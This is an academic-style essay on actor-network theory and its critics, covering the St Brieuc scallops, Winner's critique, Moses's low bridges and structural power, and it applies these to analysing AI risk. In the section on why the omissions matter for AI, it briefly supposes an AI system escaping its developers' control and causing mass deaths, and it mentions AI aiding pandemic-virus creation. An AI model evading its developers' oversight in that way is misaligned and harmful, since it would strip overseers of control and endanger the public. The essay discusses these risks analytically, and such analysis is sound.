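# Actor-network theory, structural power and absent actors in the analysis of AI risk

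## What actor-network theory is and what it is accused of missing

Actor-network theory is an approach in the social sciences that explains facts, machines and power by tracing the connections that hold them together. These connections link people to one another and to instruments, animals, documents, money and buildings. The sociologists Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed the theory in the 1980s from close studies of scientists and engineers at work, and researchers in geography, economics, management and anthropology have since taken it up. In *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, Law (1992) says the theory is about the mechanics of power, or how some people and organisations grow larger than others and keep their position despite resistance.

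Since the early 1990s, political theorists and philosophers of technology have objected that researchers who trace connections find only what is already connected. They argue that these researchers will miss power that nobody has to exercise, people who had no part in shaping a technology, and outcomes that did not happen. The dispute began over cases such as bicycles, microbes and shellfish. How it applies to AI has to be inferred from those cases, and depends on how the method works in practice.

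### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

The theory is usually introduced through Callon's study of an attempt to farm scallops in Brittany, *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986). In the early 1970s the scallop stock in St Brieuc Bay was shrinking. Three marine biologists had seen a technique in Japan in which scallop larvae attach themselves ("anchor") to collectors hung in the sea and grow there, out of reach of predators, until they are large enough to go back to the sea bed. Nobody knew whether the local species, *Pecten maximus*, would anchor in the same way.

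The biologists began by saying who the other parties were and what each wanted. The fishermen wanted a living that would last, and other scientists wanted to know more about a species that few people had studied. The scallops wanted to survive, in Callon's account, which deliberately describes people and animals in the same terms. The biologists then argued that none of these parties could get what they wanted without finding out whether *Pecten maximus* anchors, and the biologists had an experiment to answer that question. Callon calls such a position an obligatory passage point, because others must go through it to reach their own goals.

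The biologists then sought support for this claim. They put out nets to catch larvae that would otherwise have sunk or drifted away on the current, and moved them when another spot looked better. They also talked to the fishermen's elected delegates, who agreed to a long restocking programme. About a hundred larvae anchored. The biologists counted them, turned the counts into tables and curves, and discussed the results with colleagues at the oceanographic centre in Brest in November 1974.

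Callon asks who spoke for whom. A hundred larvae stood for all the scallops in the bay, a few delegates whom some of the fishermen had voted for stood for all the fishermen, and the few scientists who attended conferences stood for the rest of their profession. He compares counting larvae to counting ballots, since in both cases a small number that someone can tally represents a large, silent population. In the end three people spoke for everyone, and Callon writes that speaking for others means first silencing them.

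The alliance did not hold. In the following years the biologists' collectors came up empty, which they blamed on water temperature, currents, predators and disease. The scallops from the one good year were growing on the sea bed inside a protective concrete belt until a crowd of fishermen took them one Christmas Eve, despite their delegates' promises. Scientific colleagues, the laboratory's director and the funders grew sceptical. Lezaun (2017), in *Actor-Network Theory*, retells the case as one in which the scientists eventually succeed, but Callon's own account ends earlier, with the biologists redesigning their equipment and starting a campaign to educate the fishermen.

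### Terms and rules

In actor-network theory, an actor is anything, human or not, that affects what others do. The larvae count as actors because their failure to anchor changed how funders and colleagues behaved. Callon writes that the larvae negotiate and refuse, using the same verbs as he does for the fishermen, because he wants one vocabulary for every actor. This choice offends many readers. Law defends it by arguing that analysing people and objects in the same terms implies no view about how anyone should treat them.

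Translation is the process in which one actor redefines the interests of others so that they act with it. An early definition by Callon and Latour, which Lezaun quotes, covers everything from negotiation to violence, provided that it gives one party the authority to speak or act for another. At St Brieuc, the biologists translated the fishermen's interest in that winter's catch into an interest in the stock ten years later. A translation can be wrong about the people it describes, as the Christmas Eve raid suggests this one was about the fishermen.

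When a translation succeeds for long enough, people stop noticing it. The result is a black box, meaning a device, fact or organisation that people use without thinking about what is inside. Law gives the example of a television, which its owner sees as a single object until it breaks down and the repairer has to treat it as a mass of components. He makes the same point about the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which was an ordinary place to keep money for its small-business customers and a tangle of dubious transactions for the fraud investigators. If the collectors had filled up year after year, "*Pecten maximus* anchors" would have become a line in a textbook, and readers would have had no reason to think about nets or delegates.

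Actor-network theorists follow a rule of symmetry so that they can open a black box without prejudging its contents. They explain winners and losers in the same terms, and do the same for people and things. Callon therefore never treats the biologists' belief in anchoring as a mistake, even after the collectors come up empty. Law extends the rule to size. He holds that Napoleon is not fundamentally different from a small-time hustler, so the researcher has to find out how Napoleon became so much bigger.

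The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley were early critics of treating people and things symmetrically. They argued that a sociologist cannot question a scallop, and so has to rely on scientists' accounts of what non-humans do, usually the accounts of those who won the argument. The St Brieuc case partly supports their objection, since the list of reasons for the empty collectors came from the biologists, as Callon remarks.

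The last rule is to follow the actors. The researcher goes where the participants' dealings lead, without deciding beforehand which groups or forces matter. But there are always too many participants to follow. According to *A Brief Overview of Actor-Network Theory* (Cressman, 2009), researchers usually settle on the people building the network, typically scientists and engineers, and try to see the process from their point of view. Callon acknowledges doing this, and reports that he brought in no actor whom the three biologists had not explicitly invoked. He considers this a merit because it kept him from imposing his own categories on the bay. It also means that his study leaves out anyone the biologists overlooked.

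### The difference from the social construction of technology

Much of the criticism first targeted a neighbouring approach, the social construction of technology, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out in the 1980s. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* borrows an older and narrower rule of symmetry from the sociologist David Bloor, who wanted sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Scientists came to believe in X-rays, which exist, and some believed for a time in N-rays, which do not. Under Bloor's rule, the explanation for both beliefs lies in the social world.

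When the rule is applied to machines, an analyst cannot explain a design's success by saying that it worked better. The explanation must instead come from "relevant social groups", each a set of people who share one interpretation of an artefact. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, describe these groups as the agents in the approach. The standard example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Athletic young men enjoyed its risks, while many women and older riders saw it as a machine that would throw them. Designs multiplied until the groups agreed on what a bicycle was, a process that Pinch and Bijker call closure. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, doubts that the approach deals adequately with conflicts among such groups.

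Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes Pinch and Bijker's approach from actor-network theory by what can count as an explanation. Pinch and Bijker's approach allows only social causes, while actor-network theorists also accept natural forces and devices. In the St Brieuc case, a follower of Pinch and Bijker would ask how fishermen and scientists interpreted the collectors and whose interpretation prevailed. Callon can also cite the larvae's failure to anchor and give it as much weight as the fishermen's raid.

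The two approaches also differ in who or what they include. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* identifies a relevant social group by whether its members explicitly attribute a meaning to the artefact, which excludes people who have never expressed a view of it. Actor-network theory is broader, since an actor need not speak and only has to make a difference that somebody can detect. It still excludes anyone or anything that leaves no detectable trace.

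### What the critics say is missing

Brey holds that most of the criticisms the political theorist Langdon Winner made of the social construction of technology in 1991 also apply to actor-network theory. Critics often combine three different omissions into one complaint, and a reply that addresses one omission can leave the others unaddressed.

One thing actor-network theory is accused of missing is structural power, which comes from position in lasting social or economic relations and can work without anyone exercising it. Callon states that he explained what happened in the bay without using social norms or institutional arrangements. But suppose the delegates had agreed to the restocking plan because their members depended on the goodwill of the state bodies behind the research. No official would have had to threaten anybody, and an observer would have recorded only a friendly meeting.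 Similarly, a small AI company that rents all its computing power from a large developer might drop a product that competes with the developer's own, without being asked. Latour and Law would answer that power is the thing to be explained.

Critics also say that actor-network theory overlooks groups that are excluded or have no voice. Callon's scallop study holds up better against this criticism than its reputation suggests, because its argument is about how a few people gain the right to speak for silent populations. But every silent party in the study has a spokesman, and people whom nobody claims to represent do not appear. Even the fishermen's dissent was recorded only because they took boats into a closed area. Callon would have had nothing to report about a fisherman who disliked the plan but stayed at home that night. The AI counterpart might be the speakers of a language in which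 developers don't test their chatbots. These people have no part in the chatbots' design and may get their worst medical advice.

Outcomes that could have happened but did not, or that still could, are also hard to trace. The authorities at St Brieuc could have paid crews to leave the scallop beds alone for some years. If nobody proposed this, it left no meetings or equipment for a researcher following the biologists to find. Cressman finds the theory's vocabulary useful but concedes that the theory's reliance on case studies and observation makes it hard to identify other paths a technology could have taken. Future events raise the same difficulty. An AI system that could help someone make a pandemic virus, but has not yet done so, has left no victims or accident report to trace.

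These omissions call for different remedies. Researchers can find excluded people and interview them. They might detect structural power through comparison, for instance between companies that depend on a large developer and similar companies that do not. They cannot observe an event that has not occurred, so they have to argue from what a system is able to do, and it is not clear that actor-network theory allows for abilities that nobody has yet seen in use.

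### Why the omissions matter for AI

Two worries about AI relate to these gaps. The first is concentrated control, where a few firms, governments or people decide how to build and use powerful AI systems. Some of that control is easy to trace through contracts, shares and shipments of chips. Some of it may consist in what others refrain from doing because of their position, and the people who live with the results may be absent from the network. The second worry is a low-probability catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control and causing deaths on a very large scale. Even if the danger were real, such an event would not happen in most years, and people take it seriously because the loss would be so large.

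Brey treats most of the omissions as limits of scope. The researchers set out to explain how technologies come about, and they can do that without studying everyone those technologies affect. This seems right as far as explanation goes. Callon's account of why the alliance broke up is no worse for leaving out the people who bought the scallops.

But someone who uses the method to judge how much danger there is or who holds power will treat a finding of nothing as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the chance of finding nothing if the danger is real, divided by the chance of finding nothing if it is not. Multiplying the earlier odds of danger by this ratio gives the new odds. If the method would usually have detected the danger, the ratio is well below one, and an empty result makes danger less likely. The ratio is exactly one for a method that would find nothing in either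 case, so the odds should not change. A regulator who reads a careful network study of an AI company, sees no sign of coercion or disaster, and does not know which kind of method produced it could be reassured for no reason.

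## Langdon Winner's charge and the first replies

Langdon Winner set out his criticisms in 1991, in a talk at the closing session of a philosophy of technology conference in Puerto Rico. In 1993 the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values* published an article version, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". Winner granted that sociologists of technology had usefully shown that engineers have choices and that no outside force fixes the course of invention. He thought their careful studies had shown little else, and nothing that would help a citizen decide which machines to accept.

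Winner's main target was the social construction of technology, and most of the terms he attacks are Pinch and Bijker's. He also names Latour and Callon as members of the school, but not all of his criticisms fit them equally well, because actor-network theorists count things as actors and Pinch and Bijker do not.

### The four criticisms

Winner complained that constructivists neglect the consequences of technology. They ask how a technology came to take its form, and tend to lose interest after that. A history of the bicycle in this style ends when the groups involved agree on what a bicycle is, and does not cover how bicycles then affected courtship or the layout of towns.

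Brey describes how Bijker later found a way to include consequences. Bijker gives each group a "technological frame", meaning its shared knowledge, values, goals and model artefacts, and counts a change in that frame as a social impact. When the groups concerned with fluorescent lighting settled on a "high-intensity daylight" lamp, they had to adopt new scientific theories and goals, and Bijker treats those changes as the lamp's impact. This approach works for lighting engineers but less well for a shop assistant who gets headaches under the lamps, because a headache is not a change in anyone's theories or goals. The headache will enter the history only if the researcher has already counted shop assistants as one of the groups.

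Actor-network theory has less trouble here, since an artefact that can act can also do things nobody intended. Latour's (2004) *Which politics for which artifacts?* gives an example from his apartment building in Paris. The architects put in a steep back staircase so that servants would not meet the owners. Students now rent the servants' old rooms at the top and climb six storeys while the owners take the lift, which the architects did not intend. Winner's complaint therefore applies more to what actor-network researchers usually study than to what their theory allows. Callon ended his scallop study while the biologists were redesigning their equipment, but he could have continued it.

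Winner's argument about neglected groups comes from political theory. In the 1950s and 1960s, some American political scientists, called pluralists, measured power by studying decisions. Robert Dahl studied disputes in New Haven, Connecticut, over issues such as schools and urban redevelopment, recording who took part and whose proposals won. He found that different people won on different issues and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Critics replied that Dahl had looked only at issues that came up for decision. If some people could keep an issue from being raised, or others stayed away because they had no hope of being heard, his records would not show it. Later political scientists studied such nondecisions directly.

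Winner thought the constructivists were repeating the pluralists' mistake. Constructivists look for the groups that argued over a design, find several, and describe the result as a settlement among them. But such a study includes only groups that took part in the argument, so it cannot identify the groups that were unable to join. It also makes the bargaining look more open than it was, because the people with the most reason to object are missing.

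Winner's example was research on factory automation that left out the workers. A researcher looking for the groups that shape a new machine will find engineers, managers and suppliers. If the managers never consulted the machinists, the machinists did not shape the machine, so they are irrelevant under the rule for choosing groups. Yet the machine may determine how they spend their working day, or whether they keep their jobs. The same criticism applies to actor-network theory whenever the researcher takes the network builder's point of view, as Callon did when he included only actors whom the three biologists had invoked.

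Winner also argued that technological change has causes that do not show up in the needs and actions of particular groups. Brey finds two kinds of cause in this criticism: the deeper cultural, intellectual or social origins of people's choices, and the technology itself, which may have properties that push events in a direction nobody chose. Actor-network theorists have a good answer about the technology, since Callon's study counts the failure of scallop larvae to anchor as a cause of this kind. They have a weaker answer about the deeper origins of choices, because Callon deliberately explained events in the bay without social norms or institutions. A longer argument about structure followed, over whether this is a weakness of the theory or the point of it.

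Finally, Winner objected that constructivists refuse to judge. He discussed a building in Iraq that American forces bombed in the 1991 Gulf War. Some said it was a baby-food factory, others a weapons plant. Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretive flexibility" for the way an artefact can mean different things to different groups, and a constructivist could write a good study of how each side made its version convincing. But whether the bombing was defensible depends largely on what equipment the building contained, so a researcher who stays neutral about what the building was cannot answer that question. Actor-network theorists are open to the same objection, because their rule of symmetry also keeps them from taking sides.

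### A fault of method or of scope

In 1997, Brey thought Winner's description of the field as it stood in 1991 was mostly accurate. He treats the omission of consequences, excluded groups and evaluation as limits of scope. But the criticism about deeper causes challenges the constructivists' explanations themselves. If choices about technology have causes that a close study of groups cannot reveal, those explanations are incomplete even by the constructivists' own standard.

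This is a fair way to sort the criticisms, except that the one about excluded groups belongs partly with the one about structure. Suppose that engineers consider three designs for an automated lathe and choose the second. A study of their discussions may explain why they preferred it. But if all three designs take control of the cutting away from the machinist, the study has not explained why they all do. The reason may be that no machinist was in the room when the engineers drew up the list. If so, a study that leaves out the machinists fails to explain the design. Whether an omission matters depends on which alternatives the explanation has to rule out, and these include designs that nobody drew.

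Eduardo Aibar, a philosopher at the University of Barcelona, disputed that constructivists had to leave anyone out. In *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, Aibar (1996) argues that Winner mistook a rule of method for a moral position. Constructivists can refuse to explain a machine's success by how well it worked without thinking that all machines are equally acceptable. He adds that they know groups are unequal. Most of their case studies plainly show differences in power and resources, and the agreement that closes a controversy is seldom democratic.

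On nondecisions, Aibar says that constructivists already have the tools Winner asked for. One is Bijker's technological frame, which lets a researcher describe the knowledge and goals of a group that failed to get a hearing just as well as those of a group that succeeded. Another is the "script", a term that Madeleine Akrich and Latour brought into actor-network theory for the assumptions about users and their surroundings that designers build into an object. Latour's example was an automatic door closer that makes a door hard to use for small children, the very old and anyone carrying boxes. A researcher can establish this by watching people use the door, without finding a meeting at which somebody spoke for them.

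The script is the better answer to Winner, because it lets a researcher discover an excluded group by studying the object itself. However, it works only for people who encounter the object, and someone who lives in a town without the building will never struggle with its door. The technological frame helps to describe a group after someone has thought of including it, but it gives a researcher no reason to talk to the machinists in the first place. The reason has to come from elsewhere, such as a theory of who usually loses from automation, and a researcher who follows the actors is supposed to do without such theories. Aibar names the concepts but describes no case in which they uncovered a nondecision, so his reply shows that constructivists could study excluded groups, but not that they had.

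He also argues that since groups other than engineers have shaped technology, weaker groups could in principle do the same. Winner could accept this and still ask why they so rarely do. Aibar concedes that sociologists of technology had paid too little explicit attention to politics, and warns that their work could become purely academic if this continued. In *Do not despair*, published in the same year as Winner's article, Bijker had called for a return to politically relevant questions. By 1997 Brey could point to more studies of consequences, excluded groups and the wider social setting, and thought that some constructivists had taken Winner's criticisms seriously.

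### Whether a researcher should take sides

Mark Elam's reply to Winner, published in the same journal in 1994, was less conciliatory. According to Brey, Elam argued that liberal politics requires people not to force their views on others, and therefore not to present those views as the truth. In Elam's view, Winner was breaking that rule in a good cause by insisting on what technologies really do. The sociologist Steve Woolgar had similarly argued the year before that people should resist any definitive account of an artefact's politics, because they might otherwise accept one political interpretation as simply true.

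Brey answers that Elam and Woolgar confuse claiming that a statement is true with refusing to reconsider it. A public health official who claims that a water supply contains lead has not taken away anyone's freedom to test the water. Neither Elam nor Woolgar explains how such claims would undermine liberty, and without that explanation their argument would count against nearly all inquiry, including their own.

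Winner's three-page rejoinder to Elam ran directly after Elam's piece. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) wryly summarizes the whole exchange as ending with Woolgar pleased to have persuaded Winner that it all comes down to rhetoric. Joerges also reports a 1994 conversation in which Winner said that his own best-known example was not meant to explain anything. "It is about political choices," Winner told him. Brey's distinction would do little to satisfy someone with that view, since a field that explained technical change perfectly but did not address political choices would still fail to do what Winner wanted.

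Neutrality also raised a more practical question about whom it helps. Bijker hoped that by showing how technologies could have been different, constructivists would encourage citizens to seek control over them, but he admitted that powerful groups could use the same studies. Brey cites examples collected by Sheila Jasanoff of powerful actors doing so, and Brian Martin's finding of little evidence that constructivist studies had helped the less privileged. Brey concludes that a researcher who wants to do political analysis should drop symmetry and study technology from the weaker group's side. That would answer Winner's objection about evaluation, but the method would no longer be the one Callon and Latour proposed.

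### Robert Moses's low bridges

Winner's best-known example comes from his 1980 *Daedalus* article, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". Robert Moses directed much of the construction of New York's roads, bridges and parks from the 1920s onwards. About two hundred overpasses on Long Island, many of them over roads to the beaches, were too low for buses. According to Winner, Moses wanted to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, away from places such as Jones Beach. If he was right, the overpasses kept people out for decades without anyone giving another order. This is close to what critics mean by structural power, and it made the bridges a standard example in the field. In 1998 Joerges found 151 citations of Winner's text in one journal index, and many retellings had added details. In one of them, Winner notices the bridges himself and investigates.

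Winner had taken the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Joerges traces Caro's evidence to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, recalled that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, described measuring a clearance of eleven feet at the curb, well under the fourteen he had in mind. Nobody disputes the height, but Koppelman inferred the motive from it. Of the two, only Shapiro could report what Moses wanted, and he told Caro about it decades later.

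In 1991 Woolgar made the more general objection that Winner treated the effect of the bridges as settled, when constructivists should treat it as one contestable version among several. Joerges has some sympathy with this, since the many retellings show how easily the story changes. But he thinks Woolgar overlooks the bridges themselves, which would tear the roof off a bus that tried to drive under them, whatever anyone had written about them.

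Joerges's own objections are historical. Long Island already had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads when Moses began building the parkways in 1924, so people could reach the coast without them. Moses also followed normal practice in keeping buses off. American parkways excluded commercial vehicles, including buses, and Joerges knows of only one exception in that period, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Engineers who wrote to him added that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for no purpose. He also points out that Moses had each bridge designed to suit its surroundings, as part of a planned landscape for people in cars. Joerges still calls Moses a "structural racist", meaning that Moses carried out policies he thought progressive and that left race and class relations as they were.

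Latour reached a similar verdict with a shorter argument. He accepts that Moses discriminated against trucks, because this was in the plans. Finding discrimination against Black bus passengers in the same bridges is, he writes, "pure ideology", and close to a conspiracy theory. He has a good reason for caution, since buildings outlast their designers' intentions and have effects their designers did not intend, so nobody can reliably infer the intentions from the building. But this is an argument about motive. When Latour said that door closers discriminate against the old, he looked at who had trouble with the door and did not need to know what the manufacturer intended. By that standard, the bridges should be judged by who could get to the beach, which the plans for trucks do not settle.

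Later measurements weaken one of the historical objections. Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* reports that in 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, compared clearances on twenty New York parkways. Clearances on the Southern State Parkway, on the way to Jones Beach, were usually at least a foot lower than on the others. If the ban on buses applied to all these roads, as Joerges says, it cannot explain why the Southern State's bridges were lower. Shapiro's story would explain the difference, so the comparison makes his story more likely but doesn't prove it. A tighter budget or a taste for low stone arches could also have led to lower bridges, and someone could check the construction records for evidence of either.

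Woolgar did not think evidence of this kind could end the dispute. Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, call the bridges an urban legend, a story that nobody can finally confirm or debunk. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, replies that urban legends have no author and almost never rest on traceable documents, whereas this story has both an author and sources. He adds that his case never depended on Moses's intentions and that his own version is open to challenge too. The measurements support his objection to the urban legend label, since they made one answer more probable on a question that was supposed to be beyond evidence.

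The bridges were in some ways a poor example for Winner, because an actor-network theorist could trace every link in the chain. A powerful official gives an instruction, an engineer carries it out, and the bridge stops the bus. Winner himself wrote in 1980 that the most important cases are not like this, and that conditions often favour some people long before anyone makes a decision. A claim of that kind about Jones Beach would need evidence about everything that kept poor families from the beach, and would not need Shapiro's testimony.

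Joerges supplies some of the evidence, although he uses it to argue that the bridges had little to do with who was on the beach. Moses vetoed a branch of the railway to Jones Beach. In a 1951 report to the mayor, he wrote that an 80-cent one-way fare was keeping people away from these beaches and driving low-income families to Coney Island, which was badly overcrowded. Buses could not use the parkways, and many poor families had no car. Joerges may well be right about the bridges taken alone.

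But if the bus ban and the fare were each enough to keep a family at home, raising the bridges would have changed nothing, because buses still could not use the road. Lifting the ban alone would not have helped a family that could not afford the fare, and cutting the fare alone would not have helped a family that had no way to get there. A researcher who considers removing the obstacles one at a time will find that none of them made a difference, although together they kept the family away. This is awkward for actor-network theory, which defines an actor as anything that makes a difference. To detect the combined effect, a researcher has to consider removing several obstacles at once, or compare places where the obstacles differ. Moses's report to the mayor points to such a comparison, between Jones Beach and Coney Island.

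## The case that power has structures which network accounts miss

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, distinguished relational power, where one party gets another to give way, from structural power, where someone sets the terms on which others have to act. The families who never went to Jones Beach faced structural power, because train fares, parkway rules and the price of a car limited what they could do at the weekend before they made any plans, without anyone having to make them give way.

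Gwynn, in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, quotes Strange's definition of structural power as the power to shape the structures of the world economy within which states, companies and professional people have to operate. Strange thought it had four sources: control over security, production, credit, and knowledge and beliefs. Suppose a government bargains with a foreign bank and wins a lower interest rate on a dollar loan. The US Federal Reserve took no part in the talks, but it steers dollar interest rates and so has a large effect on what either side could offer. A researcher who followed both negotiating teams could write an accurate account of the bargaining without mentioning the Federal Reserve.

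A researcher who thought to look in Washington could still trace this kind of power, because Federal Reserve officials meet, vote and publish minutes. Critics of actor-network theory usually defend the stronger claim that a position can give its holder power even when the holder decides nothing, and that following connections will not reveal this.

### What an organisation can do that its members cannot

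Elder-Vass (2008) gives the most careful philosophical version of the claim in *Searching for realism, structure, and agency in Actor Network Theory*. Elder-Vass is a critical realist, a follower of the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, who held that things have powers because of how they are made up, even when those powers are unused or unobserved. A living cell can do things that its molecules could not do if they were not organised as a cell. Elder-Vass calls such powers emergent. He thinks scientists can explain them from the parts and the relations between the parts, but because the explanation has to include those relations, it cannot do without the whole.

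Elder-Vass applies this to organisations, whose parts are people in defined roles. If an organised group has powers that its members lack on their own, a theory limited to individual actors and the links between them will attribute those powers to the wrong party. Latour tells researchers to "keep the social flat" by putting every actor on the same level and following influence from one to the next. Elder-Vass concludes that researchers who do this cannot recognise what an organisation contributes.

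Elder-Vass takes his example from Latour's book about Aramis, a driverless transit system that French engineers planned for Paris and never completed. Latour writes that a government official on such a project may speak for all French people, for one department or only for himself, and treats this as a difference in the official's size as an actor. Elder-Vass replies that officials could commit public money only because of the posts they held. An official who resigned would have lost that power to a successor.

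A patient actor-network researcher could record most of this, including the letter of appointment, the budget, and the rules on whose signature the treasury must honour. On Elder-Vass's own account, these relations and the people in them explain the official's power. Latour also treats the airport authority, Aéroport de Paris, as an actor. Elder-Vass says that Latour thereby gives up the flat picture, but a researcher can count an organisation as one more actor without placing it on a higher level. So the Aramis case does not show that tracing must miss organisational power. It does show that a record of what one official did is not enough to establish that the power belongs to the post. To establish that, the researcher has to compare several holders of the post or infer from the rules what a successor could do.

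Unused power is a harder problem for network accounts. Elder-Vass describes actor-network theory as actualist, meaning that it includes what things do but not what they could do. Suppose a ministry could cancel a project but never threatens to. The project's engineers may still leave out anything the ministry would dislike. If they mention the ministry in their memos, a researcher can trace their caution to it. But if they have worked under the ministry for so long that they no longer think of the alternatives, the memos will contain only technical reasons. The ministry's ability to cancel the project would then explain the design but appear nowhere in the record of how the engineers chose it.

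Elder-Vass also finds Latour inconsistent, because Latour asks sociologists to examine the parts of organisations and show how they hold together, but takes it for granted that human beings can act. Human beings are also organised wholes, made of cells. If having parts prevented an organisation from having powers of its own, it would prevent a human being from having them too. This is a good reason not to rule out organisational powers in advance, but it does not establish which groups have them. Elder-Vass defends only the powers of specific collectives, such as schools and armies, and does not treat "society" as a cause of everything.

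As concepts, capitalism and patriarchy are harder to defend in this way, because they have no members or job descriptions. Tom Mills, in *What has become of critique?*, says that sociologists can use such words without believing in a hidden entity. Suppose a sociologist finds that gender strongly predicts pay and exposure to sexual violence, and that inheritance law favours sons. She can call this pattern patriarchal because it is in her data. She might not have found it by following any one pay negotiation, since each employer may have a plausible reason for the offer, and the pattern may appear only across thousands of negotiations.

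But she could not tell from her figures how the pattern comes about. She would need to look at how employers set pay. Elder-Vass agrees that his fellow critical realists have neglected this work, and he wants them to trace far more connections to find out what gives a structure its powers.

### Who can afford to build a network

Marxist critics start with the resources people have before they negotiate. In 1973 the French electricity company EDF proposed an electric car and described the kind of society in which people would drive it. *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power* (Mladenović and Prodanović, 2026) retells Callon's study of the project, in which EDF gave Renault the job of building the bodywork. Very few organisations in France could have given Renault a job. EDF's resources still did not guarantee success, as Renault later withdrew and promoted its own vision of the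 car's future.

Actor-network theorists explain an actor's power by the allies it has enlisted. Marxists object that enlisting allies takes money, premises and equipment, and that property relations largely determine who has these. *When all that is theory melts into (hot) air*, an essay comparing actor-network theory with two schools of Marxism, adds that the theory's egalitarian principles tend to disappear in practice. The theory's case studies nearly always put a human being at the centre of the network, usually an inventor or entrepreneur, and explain little about how that person came to be there.

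The essay also argues that workers and employers have lasting interests. Some constructivists hold that people's interests take shape anew with each machine, so nobody can say that managers designed a machine to serve their own interests against the workers'. The essay replies that the two sides will keep clashing over wages, working hours and control of the work as long as one lives by selling its labour to the other. It draws on a model from autonomist Marxism, a tradition that grew out of Italian workers' struggles, in which workers organise, employers break up the group with new machines and working methods, and workers then find new grounds for unity. The groups and their demands change each time, but the conflict between employer and employee remains.

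Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, explains why Marx did not need greedy or scheming employers to account for machines like the automated lathe, which transfers control of the cutting from the machinist to the managers. In Marx's theory, competition and workers' resistance force owners to act in certain ways or go out of business. One owner might buy the lathe for its accuracy, another to speed up deliveries and another to weaken a union. An interviewer would hear three different, sincere reasons. But if the owners who kept relying on skilled machinists went bankrupt, none of these reasons explains why almost every surviving factory has the same kind of lathe.

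This is the most convincing kind of structural explanation, because it identifies a cause that nobody in the surviving factories has to know about. It also shows what is wrong with studying only successful network builders. Suppose that 100 inventors have capital and 1,000 do not, and that their designs are equally good. If 20 of the inventors with capital succeed and 10 of those without it do, an inventor with capital is twenty times as likely to succeed. But a third of the success stories will be about inventors without capital, so someone who read only those 30 stories might think that capital helped only a little.

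Actor-network theory may still be able to account for property, since owners have deeds, courts enforce them, and both leave records. The essay grants that researchers might in principle extend a local study outwards until it covers everything that sociologists call large-scale, as Latour says they can. But it objects that this would be very cumbersome, and that constructivists had mostly not done it. After three decades of research, they had paid disproportionately little attention to military technology and workplace machinery. Broader studies could address that part of the complaint, but adding more links to the story of a successful firm will not correct for the omission of firms that failed. Researchers have to seek those firms out, and they need some reason to do so.

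Marxists have to meet the same standard of evidence. If a lathe that needs less skill is cheaper to run, a factory owned by its workers might buy one too, in which case the conflict between owners and workers would not explain the design. Comparing worker-owned and investor-owned factories in the same trade would be one way to find out.

### Whose account the researcher tells

Several critics think that actor-network studies favour the powerful because the researchers try to be neutral. In *Is Actor Network Theory Critique?*, Whittle and Spicer (2008) make this argument about studies of organisations and say they are not attacking the theory as a whole. They argue that describing existing networks in apparently neutral terms reinforces those networks. They also argue that researchers tend to assume a network builder has definite interests from the start and can reshape everyone else's.

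Whittle and Spicer cite a study in which senior managers enlisted others to get a new manufacturing system adopted. They would expect a study of such a factory to report what the workers thought of the change. *What Critical Media Studies Should Not Take from Actor-Network Theory* (Teurlings, 2017) similarly warns media scholars against a style of description that relies on the victor's account. It recommends a "weak" version of the theory, which they could use while still trying to change an unjust social order.

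The argument holds only if researchers who follow the actors pick up those actors' way of describing events. It also depends on successful people being easier to follow, since they tend to leave more documents and have more reason to talk, and on researchers having little basis for correcting these people's accounts once they have given up independent ideas about class or power.

Only the last of these comes from the theory itself. A researcher using it could follow the machinists instead of the managers. Whittle and Spicer acknowledge that several of the founding studies were about failures, including Callon's scallops and Latour's Aramis, so the theory can be applied without a victor. But at St Brieuc, Callon kept to the biologists' point of view, even though the fishermen wrecked their plan. These studies give more attention to people who try to build networks, whether or not they succeed,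 than to the people they try to organise, so "bias towards the victors" is a slightly inaccurate description of the fault.

Whittle and Spicer also complain that actor-network theorists make no moral distinction between persuading people and intimidating or bribing them. This matters more when the pressure comes from people's circumstances than when someone makes a threat, because a neutral researcher will report a threat and readers can condemn it for themselves. Suppose a worker accepts the new manufacturing system because the town has no other large employer. The researcher truthfully writes that the worker agreed, but since no manager made a threat, readers cannot tell from the report that the worker had little choice. The researcher would have to ask what would have happened if the worker had refused, and researchers are more likely to ask this if they already suspect that jobs give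 employers power.

Mills thinks that Latour and Callon are also selective about whom they treat neutrally. Callon studied how economists' models help to create the markets they describe, and he advised sociologists to investigate this process rather than attack the models for being too simple. Latour, however, attacks critical sociologists for imposing ideas such as power and society on the people they study. Mills points out that early sociologists won over politicians, officials and educated readers to the idea of society, much as economists won people over to their idea of markets. A consistent researcher would then study how the sociologists did it rather than tell them they were wrong. This is a fair criticism of Latour and Callon, but it shows only that they broke their own rule of neutrality, under which a researcher would attack neither Marxists nor economists.

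A better objection to neutrality comes from its history, which Mills takes from Collins and Yearley. Latour began as a sociologist among biologists at the Salk Institute in California. He could not judge the evidence they were arguing about, so it was reasonable for him to leave aside who was right. A sociologist who studies wages can judge the evidence. If a company says that it pays men and women equally for the same work, she can ask for the payroll and check. If the claim were false, leaving the question open because the method requires it would help the company.

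The critics want different remedies. Whittle and Spicer fault Callon for giving objects real properties, as when he partly blames the failure of the electric car on a catalyst in its fuel cells, while Elder-Vass complains that the theory is not realist enough. Whittle and Spicer admit a tension in their own position, since they doubt claims about reality but rely on claims about real inequality. Elder-Vass's position fits the charge about structural power better, because someone who says that employers have power over workers means that this is true whatever anyone thinks about it.

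### Adding structure to the tracing of connections

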